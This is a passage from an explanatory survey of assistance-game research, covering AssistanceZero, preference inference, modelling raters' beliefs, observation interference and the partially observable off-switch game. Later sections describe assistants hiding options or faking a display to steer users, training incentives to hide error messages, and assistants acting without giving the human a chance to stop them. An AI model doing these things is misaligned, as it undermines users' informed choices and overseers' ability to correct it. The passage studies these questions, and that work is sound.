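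There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Only the plan is hidden, so the assistant's uncertainty is almost entirely about preferences. But the hidden plan also makes the site harder to predict, because the site's next state depends on the player's actions, which depend on the plan.

### How the assistant plans

The algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate many continuations from the current position, concentrating on the promising ones. The search requires knowing what position each move leads to and what reward it brings. The assistant doesn't know either of these because both depend on the player's plan, which it has to infer.

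AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that makes four predictions from the history of the game:

- the probability of each block type in each cell of the finished house
- the probability of each action the player might take next
- the total reward still to come
- which actions the assistant should try, as a probability for each

In each simulation, the search chooses an action for the assistant, draws an action for the player from the predicted probabilities and works out how the site would then look. It estimates the reward as

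R̂ = Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) p(θ | h′),

where the sum runs over the possible plans and h′ is the history with the two new actions added. The network then makes new predictions from h′, and the simulation continues until it reaches a history that the search hasn't tried before. There it uses the network's estimate of the reward still to come. Later simulations favour actions with good average results so far, and actions that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried. The more often the search has tried an action, the more likely the assistant is to take it.

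The reward for placing a block depends only on the plan for that cell, so the assistant can compute the expected reward from the probabilities for that cell, without summing over all 10⁴⁰⁰ plans. The same linearity let the drinks robot plan with an average reward. With 1,100 cells and ten possibilities for each, the network has to predict 11,000 numbers.

These numbers don't record which cells go together, for example that the top row of a wall is either all there or all missing. The search can still account for such links because the network makes new predictions for every simulated history. If the simulated player adds one block to the top row, the network can raise the probabilities for the rest of the row. The search can therefore assign value to waiting to see what the player does, which a planner with a fixed average plan could not.

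The network learns by playing with a simulated player whose plan the training program knows. The program penalises the network by −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the true plan. On average, this penalty is smallest when the network's probabilities are correct given the history, so the network learns to approximate Bayesian updating without applying Bayes' rule. A second penalty discourages sudden changes in the network's predictions, because otherwise the network fits the most recent houses too closely. Without this second penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from about 25 per cent to 18 per cent.

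### A wall that is one block too tall

In one game that Laidlaw and colleagues show on video, the assistant had built the stone walls one block too tall. The player broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then helped her break the rest. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Suppose the player has laid three rows of a wall, and the assistant is 80 per cent sure that the plan has a fourth. Placing a block in that row is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The assistant also thinks a cell in the garden has a 50 per cent chance of needing a block. A block there is worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so the assistant leaves the garden alone and lays the ten blocks of the fourth row.

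The player now breaks one of the ten. Suppose she would do this on a given turn with probability 0.2 if the plan had no fourth row, and with probability 0.005, by a slip, if it did. The assistant's belief in a fourth row should fall to

0.8 × 0.005 / (0.8 × 0.005 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.09.

Breaking any of the other nine blocks is now worth 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82, so the assistant breaks them. If the player had left the row alone on that turn, the assistant's belief in a fourth row would have risen to 0.83.

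Guessing is fairly safe here because the player can undo the assistant's mistakes. A wrong block loses 1, but removing it earns the 1 back, so the error mainly wastes time. The crate in the previous section, by contrast, stayed stuck in the corner permanently. The game therefore provides little evidence about how such an assistant would behave if a wrong guess did permanent damage.

### Comparisons with other methods

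Laidlaw and colleagues first compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts the agent's policy directly in response to rewards. Each assistant worked with the same simulated player on 1,000 houses that were not in the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
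|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, search switched off after training | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

PPO has to learn both what the player wants and how to help her from the same noisy rewards. Early in training, most blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The best version of PPO received rewards only for its own actions, plus a training signal for choosing the right type of block. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might learn to stop the player from acting so it could take those actions itself.

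AssistanceZero also outperformed two imitation methods modelled on the training of language models. The first trained a network on 10,000 simulated games to predict a player's next action without seeing the plans. Much like an autocomplete tool for programmers, it took the predicted action when it was confident enough. The second method trained this network further to copy a human expert who had helped other players. A more skilled simulated player needed 245 actions alone, 240 and 241 with the two imitation methods, and 179 with AssistanceZero, which built 26 per cent of the house.

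These gaps don't show that imitation must fail. The expert's moves came from only nine games, while AssistanceZero trained on about 8 million simulated steps. It also trained with the same simulated player used in this second test. Laidlaw and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual next stage in training language models, in which people compare an assistant's responses. They thought it would be hard to apply here because most of an assistant's actions are movements, and it is unclear how a person would judge whether going left was more helpful than going up.

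A study with 16 human players addressed the concern about simulated players. After a practice round, each participant built the same house four more times: alone, with the copying assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied, and the participants did not know which assistant they had. They rated the copying assistant's helpfulness at 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

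The study shows that the assistant can help people it did not train with. But the participants had a fixed plan, displayed as a transparent blueprint over the site, so they always knew exactly what they wanted. People designing their own house might build part of it to see whether they like it, and an assistant that treated each block as a step in a finished plan could misread them.

### A model of how people build

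In *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor objects that inference becomes impractical in larger environments and over longer periods. AssistanceZero weakens this objection, since its games last up to 1,500 steps. The contributor also objects that nobody has a satisfactory model of how people's preferences relate to what they do. This problem remains because an assistant trained with a simulated player learns to interpret that player's behaviour.

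Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of the player. Two learned to build by maximising reward, and one of them approximated the exp(βQ) rule from the first section. Three learned to imitate human players from 18 games played by five people. The last three combined imitation with tree search, so they chose actions that were both rewarding and typical of people.

The researchers used cross-entropy, a score for which lower is better, to measure how well each model predicted real players' actions. They also measured how much of a house each model built alone in ten minutes.

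| Player | Prediction error (cross-entropy) | House built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser, approximating exp(βQ) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers built too quickly and predicted people poorly. Pure imitation predicted people best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. Imitation with search came close to people on both measures. The researchers also tested each assistant with all eight players. Assistants trained with the reward maximisers did worst overall, and those trained with a mix of imitation and search did best. The exp(βQ) rule is convenient for calculations, but these results are a reason not to train an assistant with it when data on real people are available.

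Conversation raises the same problem. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in assistance games, with a second language model playing the user and possibly learning from real chats. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) suggests that learning from real users matters. Training with larger simulated users produced stronger assistants when the simulators had learned from real users' messages, but not when they only played the role of a user.

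*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) gives the assistant a model of the user that differs from the simulated user in its experiments. The assistant therefore has to cope with some error in its assumptions, which helps keep the tests from being overly favourable.

### A player who builds to be understood

The search-based simulated player plans as if the assistant did nothing, so she doesn't deliberately build in a way that reveals her plan, though real people might. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows what a robot can gain by expecting people to do this.

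In the example, a person and a robot have stacked one block on another. Each will add one more, and the person goes first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each wrong one loses 1. Suppose the robot initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to her wanting the wide shape.

A literal robot assumes that she builds as if she were alone. If she wanted the wide shape, she would place her block at the side. If she wanted the tall one, she could start with either block, so she would choose the side half the time. When she places a block at the side, the robot raises its probability for the wide shape from 0.2 to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 0.33. The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot completes it by putting its block on top. If she places her block on top instead,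 the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the tall shape.

A person who wants the wide shape cannot get it from this robot. If b is the robot's initial belief in the wide shape, its belief after she places a block at the side is at most 2b/(1 + b), even if it assumes she never makes mistakes. That limit, which Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call an inference ceiling, is below one half whenever b is below one third.

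To get past the ceiling, the robot first imagines a person who anticipates how the literal robot would respond. It also assumes that the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes, choosing its block by the exp(βQ) rule with β equal to 1. The expected rewards for this person are then:

| Her first block | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
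| on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

She now has a reason to start at the side for the wide shape and on top for the tall one. The actual robot assumes that she reasons this way, so when it sees a block at the side, it concludes that she wants the wide shape and adds another block there. The pair can earn the maximum of 2 for either shape. She gives up nothing to teach the robot, because she can build the tall shape in either order, whereas the human in the office-supplies example had to give up 0.04.

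Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in the limit where both players are perfectly rational, one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies if every goal has its own signal and no signal reduces the reward. They checked the method by computation on the block example, without human participants.

The teaching-aware robot can do worse with someone who doesn't teach. If she wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, the robot wrongly adds a second block there, and they earn 0. If there is a 0.2 chance that she wants the wide shape, the teaching-aware robot earns an average of 1.2 with people who build as if alone and 2 with people who teach. The literal robot averages 1.6 with both. The teaching-aware robot is therefore better on average only if more than half of users teach.

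Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to this kind of worry by saying that their robot responds more to what people do, which gives people more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate. In the example, anyone who knows the convention can get either shape. That seems like an advantage for someone who uses the same robot every day, but less of one for someone using it for the first time.

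### Goals that nobody can list

The house plan is hidden, but each cell has only ten known possibilities. A person who asks for help in conversation, however, may want something the designer did not list. Ma and colleagues therefore propose open-universe assistance games, which replace the single parameter θ with a set of goals in ordinary language. The set can grow, shrink or change during the conversation, and the reward is the number of current goals the agent has satisfied. For example, a shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", then specify a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later add that it must contain no dairy.

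Exact inference over all possible sentences is intractable, so Ma and colleagues use a method called GOOD (goals from open-ended dialogue). After each round of conversation, a language model proposes new or revised sets of goals, including goals the user only implied. It removes unlikely sets and ranks the rest. The agent then acts on the likely sets and can ask about the uncertain ones.

In one version of GOOD, a language model ranks sets of goals by comparing them in pairs. The more likely set gets two win points, and the other gets two loss points. If both seem equally likely, each gets one win point, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets one loss point. A set's score is the share of its points that are win points, so a set with eight win points and two loss points scores 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. The score measures how often the language model rates that set above the others, so any errors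 in the model's judgement affect it. It is not the probability that the user has those goals, since several sets can score above one half at once.

Ma and colleagues tested the ranking on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of 20 candidates included four versions of the right answer, pairwise comparison picked one of them every time, while other ways of prompting the language model succeeded between 56 and 63 per cent of the time. In a harder test, a language model generated ten candidates, with no guarantee that the right answer was among them. Pairwise comparison then succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, slightly less than a model that answered the question directly. The method ranks well, but it cannot choose a goal that is missing from the candidates, so its success is limited by their quality.

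The researchers also ran simulated conversations about groceries, household tasks and programming. In every domain, at least one version of GOOD matched or beat agents that used only the conversation or a summary of it, at a slightly higher cost per round. This comparison somewhat favors GOOD because it uses the best of several versions. Language models simulated the users and did most of the scoring, though in a small check their scores for final carts and robot actions correlated strongly with those of human raters.

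An assistant could also avoid the problem by not inferring goals. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to write the parts of a program that a language model finds highly predictable and leave the rest to the programmer, so she makes the design decisions without having to type the routine code. The assistant needs no list of goals, but it can't help with a choice that depends on what she in particular wants.

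### Does the network reason like an assistant?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has worked on assistance games, considers them a good framework but doubts they are a solution if advanced AI comes from scaling up deep learning. In his view, training is then a search for a program that scores well, and the intelligence lies in the program it finds. To provide the safety benefits of an assistance game, that program would itself have to be uncertain about what people want and learn it by observing them. But training only constrains how the program behaves on the training inputs. Many programs behave the same way on those inputs, and only some of them reason as an assistance game prescribes.

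Shah would be more enthusiastic about assistance games if advanced AI came from explicit planning or search. AssistanceZero seems to fit that description, since it predicts the player's plan and uses the prediction in its search. Yet the assistant did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training. It then acted directly on the network's recommendations, and the design doesn't guarantee that these depend on the network's prediction of the plan. They may well depend on it, because the same internal layers produce both, but a good score in the game doesn't show that they do.

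Laidlaw and colleagues also trained some of the PPO assistants to predict the plan. The best PPO assistant, which did not make these predictions, built 7.2 per cent of the house, while the most comparable one that did built 2.8 per cent. An agent can evidently learn to predict a goal without learning to use the prediction well.

Shah also objects that assistance games require explicit probability distributions over very large sets of reward functions, and that we lack good techniques for this. AssistanceZero provides one for goals that divide neatly into cells. It also shows that a deep network trained in an assistance game can help real people with unfamiliar houses. But those houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so Shah's main objection stands. We can't tell from the results whether the network would remain uncertain and accept correction in a situation unlike its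 training.

Predicting the plan separately allows a partial check of the assistant. Engineers could put it in unusual situations and look for blocks it places where the network gives them a low probability. Many such blocks would suggest that the assistant was not acting on its stated belief. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because the belief and the actions could both be wrong in the same way.

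## An assistant and a human who see different things

The Minecraft player and her assistant could both see the whole building site. Outside a game, people often act on beliefs that may be wrong. Suppose a woman walks to a bakery on a Monday, and her assistant knows it is closed that day. If she wants bread and thinks the shop is open, the assistant should tell her that it isn't. But she may already know that and just be out for a walk, in which case the assistant should leave her alone.

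What the assistant learns from her walk depends on what it assumes she believes. Suppose it starts at even odds between her wanting bread and wanting a walk. If she wants a walk, she passes the bakery with probability 0.3. If she wants bread, that probability is 0.9 when she thinks the shop is open and 0.05 when she knows it is closed. If the assistant assumes she knows the opening hours, it lowers its probability for bread from 0.5 to 0.14. If it assumes she thinks the shop is open, it raises the probability to 0.75. If it considers both beliefs equally likely, it ends up at 0.61.

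### Wishes, beliefs and errors

Even if the assistant is sure that she wants bread, it can't tell from the walk how much she wants it. Suppose the walk costs her 2, and she goes if the value of the bread times her probability that the shop is open is more than 2. She may be 90 per cent sure that it is open and value the bread at 3, or be 30 per cent sure and value it at 9. Both products are 2.7, so she goes either way. But if the assistant could get bread from another shop at a cost of 5 to her, it should do so only if she values the bread at 9.

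She may also make mistakes that have nothing to do with her beliefs about the shop, such as walking there out of habit. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), the paper by Armstrong and Mindermann that De Peuter and Kaski cite, shows how little behaviour reveals when an observer doesn't know how a person errs. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner, which is whatever process turns the reward function into behaviour. The observer sees only the behaviour. At least three descriptions fit any behaviour at all:

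- The planner is perfectly rational, and the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else.
- The planner always picks the worst action, and the reward function is the negative of the one above.
- The planner ignores the reward function, which could then be anything.

All three descriptions predict the same behaviour in every situation, so more observation cannot distinguish between them. The shopper with a negative β was an example of the second. An assistant that accepted the first description would help the woman do whatever she was doing, while one that accepted the second would try to stop her.

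Preferring the simplest description does not rule out these contrived ones. Suppose a description's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program for it. A program that contains the woman's real preferences and biases can also compute her behaviour, so a program for her behaviour alone need be hardly any longer, and it may be shorter. Each contrived description needs only that behaviour and a short fixed rule, so it is at most slightly more complex than the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add assumptions about the person that cannot be inferred from her behaviour.

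People make such assumptions all the time. If the woman pulls at the locked door, reads the notice and turns back, most observers would conclude that she wanted bread and was wrong about the opening hours. This conclusion seems safe, but it depends on the assumption that people who discover a mistake usually change course.

### Modelling what the person believes

An observer who knows what the person believes has one fewer unknown. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Lang and Forré, applies this to people who rate AI systems' behaviour. When a task is complex, a rater may misunderstand what the system did, so her rating measures the value of what she thinks happened. Lang and Forré propose modelling her beliefs and using the model to interpret her ratings.

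A small example shows what this can achieve. A rater gives 10 to a run in which she saw a software installation succeed. She gives 8 to another run, where she saw only a short, clean report and thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it hid a failure. If y is the value of a hidden failure to her, then

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × y = 8,

so y is −10. A system that took her ratings at face value would instead learn that a clean report is worth 8 even when it hides a failure.

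Her ratings can leave some of her preferences ambiguous. Suppose a hidden failure may be either a harmless warning or a loss of data, and she considers the two equally likely whenever she reads a clean report. Her ratings then determine only the average of the two values, −10. The warning could be worth 0 and the loss of data −20, or both could be worth −10. The inference also depends on the assumed model of her beliefs. If she actually thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure, the same ratings would imply that y is 0.

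Lang and Forré analyse when this ambiguity remains, and they look for conditions weaker than having an exact model of the rater's beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of large pretrained models could stand in for those beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would still apply, because this approach assumes that the model's representations match the rater's beliefs. Researchers can partly check that assumption, for example by asking raters what they think happened.

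### Why uncertain choices can reveal more

A person's uncertainty can make her preferences harder to infer, as it has so far, but Laidlaw and Russell (2021) show in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that it can also make them easier to infer. In one example, an official decides whether to quarantine travellers who may have a dangerous disease. If a traveller has a perfectly accurate negative test, every official lets him go, so the decision reveals nothing about the official. If he has some symptoms and no test, the decision depends on how the official weighs public health against freedom of movement.

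Let q be the probability that the traveller is ill, given the evidence. Detaining a healthy traveller incurs a loss of c, and releasing a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the single number c is enough, because any set of losses for the four combinations of decision and truth leads to the same choices as some value of c, provided the right decision is always better than the wrong one. The expected loss is q(1 − c) from releasing the traveller and (1 − q)c from detaining him. The official should therefore detain him when q is at least c.

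An official who considers releasing a sick traveller nine times as bad as detaining a healthy one has a c of 0.1. One who considers them equally bad has a c of 0.5. If a traveller has a 30 per cent chance of being ill, the first official detains him and the second releases him. An observer who watches many decisions can find c, the probability of illness at which the official switches from release to detention. The decisions work like Boutilier's standard gambles, but nobody has to question the official.

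Finding c to within ε takes a number of decisions proportional to 1/(pε), where p measures the frequency of cases close to the threshold. Halving either ε or p requires about twice as many decisions. If the right decision is always obvious, p is 0 and no number of decisions is enough to find c.

The result covers separate decisions between two options and requires the observer to know how likely each traveller is to be ill given what the official saw. The official may be imperfect in certain ways. For example, she may ignore part of the evidence and choose the best rule based on the rest. If the observer knows which evidence she uses, it can still recover c exactly. Otherwise, it can do so under a further condition on the rules she might be using.

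The bakery case is harder because the assistant has to guess what the woman believes about the opening hours, whereas Laidlaw and Russell's observer knows the probabilities. If the official's c was 0.2 but she believed every risk to be twice as high as it is, she would start detaining travellers at a true risk of 10 per cent. An observer who assumed that her beliefs were accurate would conclude that she considers releasing a sick traveller nine times as bad as detaining a healthy one, when she considers it four times as bad. Choices under uncertainty therefore reveal preferences well only if the observer has some other way to learn the beliefs behind them.

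### A game in which both sides see only part of the world

An assistant can also change what the person sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a version of the assistance game in which each player may see only part of the world. The states, actions, transition function and shared reward are the same as in the CIRL game, but each player receives a private observation at every step. The probability of a pair of observations, O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A), depends on the new state and both players' actions, so each player can affect what the other sees. Each player's policy depends only on their own observations and actions, and the human's observations include θ.

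Finding the best pair of policies is much harder than in CIRL, because in general no single belief summarises what both players know. If the players could share all their observations, the game would again reduce to an ordinary POMDP.

Emmons and colleagues ask whether an assistant that shares the human's reward would ever interfere with her observations. They call an action interfering if another available action has the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but gives her a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who doesn't know the state could produce the second from the first by deleting parts or adding noise.

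Interference in this sense does not necessarily give the human false beliefs. If she knows the assistant's policy, she can account for the interference, so she is less certain but her probabilities are still correct. Emmons and colleagues therefore avoid the word "deception". This reasoning does not apply to a person who doesn't know that the assistant interferes.

In many cases, the assistant has no reason to interfere with what the human sees. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation succeeds half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't, or do nothing, which is worth 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing. If the assistant first turns logging on, she runs the experiment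 only when the installation has worked, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its failures. By contrast, earlier work by Lang and others, which Emmons and colleagues cite, found that training on human feedback can give a system an incentive to hide error messages.

They prove more generally that if the human's observations always contain everything the assistant has seen, at least one best pair of policies involves no interference. They then identify three situations in which the assistant has a reason to interfere.

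### Hiding options to pass on information

The assistant may know something that it can tell the human only by hiding information from her. In another example, the human asks for a list of the available CUDA versions and picks one to install. Some of the versions are incompatible with her other software. The assistant knows which ones, but it can only remove versions from the list. A compatible version is worth 1 and an incompatible one 0. If one of four versions is compatible, a random pick from the full list is worth 0.25 on average. If the assistant removes the other three, she picks the compatible one and gets 1.

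Removing a version counts as interference, because the full list contains everything in the shortened one. Yet every optimal pair of policies in this game includes such a removal. The human is fully rational here, and she can make the right choice even if she assumes the shortened list is complete.

This seems to conflict with the result that free information never hurts a decision maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy instead of single actions. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't learn from the full list. They prove that in at least one optimal pair of policies, the assistant never interferes at the policy level. By this standard, even doing nothing can be interference. For example, if the assistant knows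 that a door is locked and trying the handle in front of the human would have no downside, not trying it withholds information from her.

The assistant no longer needs to remove versions if it can tell her everything it has seen. Emmons and colleagues expect interference to remain relevant in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them. They point out that assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini already search the web for people and return only summaries.

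The example also assumes that the assistant is right about compatibility. If the assistant wrongly removed the only version that works, the human could not choose it and might never find out that it existed. A label next to each version would give her the same information and still let her disagree.

### Changing a choice to learn a preference

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the human wants. Suppose she has to choose between two general-purpose computers for a job, one with an Intel processor and one with an AMD processor. She slightly prefers one brand and strongly prefers one type of machine, either general-purpose or with graphics chips. The assistant knows neither preference, but it will later have to choose between the two types for her. The right type will be worth 10 to her and the wrong type 0.

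If the assistant shows her the two machines as they are, she picks her favourite brand, which is worth 1, and the assistant learns nothing about the strong preference. Its later choice then has even odds of matching that preference, so it is worth 5 on average. If the assistant makes one machine look as if it has graphics chips, it learns from her choice which type she prefers. She may lose 1 by getting the wrong brand, but the later choice is now worth 10.

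Here the result depends on the human choosing whatever gives her the most right away, without trying to inform the assistant. She doesn't have to make mistakes. A human who played the game optimally could pick the first machine to signal that she likes graphics chips and the second to signal that she doesn't, and the assistant would have no need to interfere. Emmons and colleagues consider such a code implausible because she and the assistant would have to agree on it beforehand and she would have to ignore her taste in brands.

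The reason to interfere also disappears if both sides can send messages, because the human can then state her preference. Emmons and colleagues accept that asking is reasonable before a single decision, but they have in mind assistants that make so many decisions that constant questions would be a burden. This does not seem a strong defence of the false display, because one question about machine types would provide the same information for all later jobs without misleading a person who trusts the screen.

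### Simplifying a choice for someone who makes mistakes

The remaining reason applies only when the human makes mistakes. Suppose she has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that says only which setting is better. With the summary, she knows that the better setting is worth 4 on average.

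A rational person would choose correctly with either text and get 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues instead assume that she follows the exp(βQ) rule with β = 1. After reading the manual, she chooses the better setting with probability 0.999 when it is worth 7, but only 0.73 when it is worth 1, so her average reward is (7 × 0.999 + 1 × 0.73)/2, or about 3.86. With the summary, she always chooses between 4 and 0 and picks the better setting with probability 0.98, so her average reward is about 3.93. The assistant should therefore withhold the manual, even though neither player has any private information.

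The effect arises because the rule makes a person careless when little is at stake, and she can't tell this from the summary. Emmons and colleagues instead attribute it to a long manual being easier to misread, but the calculation doesn't include the length of the text. The summary's advantage is small, and it reverses for a very careless person. If β is 0.1, the manual is worth about 2.60 and the summary 2.39. The rule also predicted real players poorly in the Minecraft study, so this example is weak evidence about how assistants should treat actual people.

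### How much to hide

Emmons and colleagues use a simulated shopping game to examine when hiding information does more good than harm. Each of five products has two attributes drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one attribute of every product. The assistant sees the other attribute of some products and can hide any of the five. The human then chooses among the rest by the exp(βQ) rule, using only the attribute she can see. Hiding products with a low second attribute passes on what the assistant knows, but it may also remove a product that she would rightly have chosen.

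The researchers averaged the payoffs over 30,000 trials for each setting. When the human chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products, which amounts to making the choice for her. When she chose more carefully, it did better by hiding fewer. If the assistant knew nothing she didn't know, hiding products only did harm, but the more it knew, the more it gained by hiding some.

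The extreme cases are simple enough to calculate exactly:

| Products hidden | Random human, fully informed assistant | Perfectly careful human, fully informed assistant | Perfectly careful human, uninformed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.38 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 1.17 | 1.42 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

A "fully informed" assistant sees the second attribute of all five products. With a careful human, it does best by leaving her two or three products to choose from, because her choice then uses what both of them know. If it could tell her its numbers, she could add the two attributes herself and always pick the best product, which would beat every entry in the table. The model does not include this option. No real people took part. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could show users when they interfere and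 let users override the interference.

### An off switch when both sides know something

In the basic off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an assistant never loses by waiting for a rational human, because the human knows everything the assistant knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption by giving the human and the assistant each a private observation. It keeps the assistant's three options and the shared payoff.

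In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job, which is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind it has. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

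| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, the human expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from letting it go ahead, so she stops it. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she lets it go ahead. The average payoff over the four cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Now suppose the assistant runs legacy code immediately and waits only when the code is modern. When it waits, the human still stops it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. Legacy code then runs on both versions, and modern code runs only where it works, so the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues show that this is the best the two can do. The human is perfectly rational and shares the assistant's payoff, yet half the time the assistant acts without giving her a chance to stop it.

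The assistant gains by acting because the human can't see the code. If the assistant waited with legacy code, she would stop the action on version 1.0, where it is worth 3, and allow it on version 2.0, where it loses 1. If the assistant could tell her which kind of code it had, it could always wait, and she would allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always wait without loss if the human's observation includes all the useful information in the assistant's. If the assistant's observation includes all the useful information in the human's, the assistant never needs to wait. Both results hold even when neither player knows the full state.

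### More information can mean less waiting

Garber and colleagues show that telling the human more or telling the assistant less can make the assistant wait less often, even though these two results suggest that designers could use either change to make it wait more often.

In a variant of the file example, the human's computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely.

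| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. She stops the assistant on both, because running the code on those versions has an average payoff of −0.75. She lets it run the code on 2.0. The assistant's best policy is always to wait, which gives an average payoff of 1.

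If the human sees the full version, she can allow type B code on version 1.1 and still stop it on 1.0, where it would lose 5. But she can't see the type of code, so she would make the same decisions for type A, stopping it on 1.0, where it is worth 1, and allowing it on 1.1, where it loses 2. The assistant therefore runs type A code immediately and waits only with type B. The average payoff rises to 8/6, or about 1.33. If the assistant still always waited, her extra knowledge would raise the payoff only to about 1.17.

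An assistant that knows less may also wait less. In another example, the human is a novice or an expert programmer, and her code has few, some or many bugs. The assistant can fix them but may introduce new ones. With few, some or many bugs, the fix is worth 2, 3 or 4 respectively for a novice, and −4, −1 or 2 for an expert. An assistant that can see the number of bugs acts at once when there are many, since both programmers benefit, and otherwise waits. When it waits, the expert stops it and the novice doesn't, and the average value is 11/6. If the assistant can't tell "some" from "many", it does best to act in either case and wait only when there are few bugs. It then waits in a third of cases instead of two thirds, and the average falls to 10/6.

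Limited communication can have a similar effect. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant makes one of three observations, two of them rare. If it can't send messages, it always waits. If it can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell the human which of the two rare observations it has made, and acts without her when it makes the common one. It then waits only in the rare cases, which can be made arbitrarily rare. With three messages, it can report everything it sees, and it goes back to always waiting.

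In all these games, giving the players more information or more messages never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies. It lets them run the code in a better set of cases, but the assistant may have to wait more often or less often to achieve this.

This guarantee about payoffs fails if the human ignores what she could infer from the assistant's decision to wait. In an example from Garber and colleagues, such a human can't distinguish two situations and allows the right actions because the average payoff across both is positive. Once she can distinguish them, she blocks the action in the situation where its average payoff is slightly negative, although the assistant would have asked her only when the action was good. The extra information lowers her average payoff from 1/2 to 1/3, so the assistant would have a reason to keep it from her, as in the games of Emmons and colleagues.

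An assistant that bypasses the human in these games does so for her benefit, but Garber and colleagues argue that she still has reason to worry, because the payoffs in the model may leave out some of what she cares about. In the file example, suppose that running legacy code on version 2.0 actually loses 20 because it damages files she needs, while the assistant still uses a payoff of −1. The policy that was worth 1.75 is now worth (3 − 20 + 5)/4 = −3. If the assistant had waited every time, a human who knew the true figure would have refused every time, and the payoff would have been 0.

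## A customer-service agent that must ask the user or check the records

The assistant in the last section already had part of the information it needed, but a customer-service agent often starts with none. Suppose a traveller asks an airline's agent to move her to a later flight. Only she knows whether "later" means this evening or tomorrow, and only the airline's database shows which flights exist and whether her ticket allows a change. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar flight change in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* to introduce a problem they call uncertainty routing. When a language-model agent is unsure what to do next, it must decide whether to get the missing information from the user or from the records.

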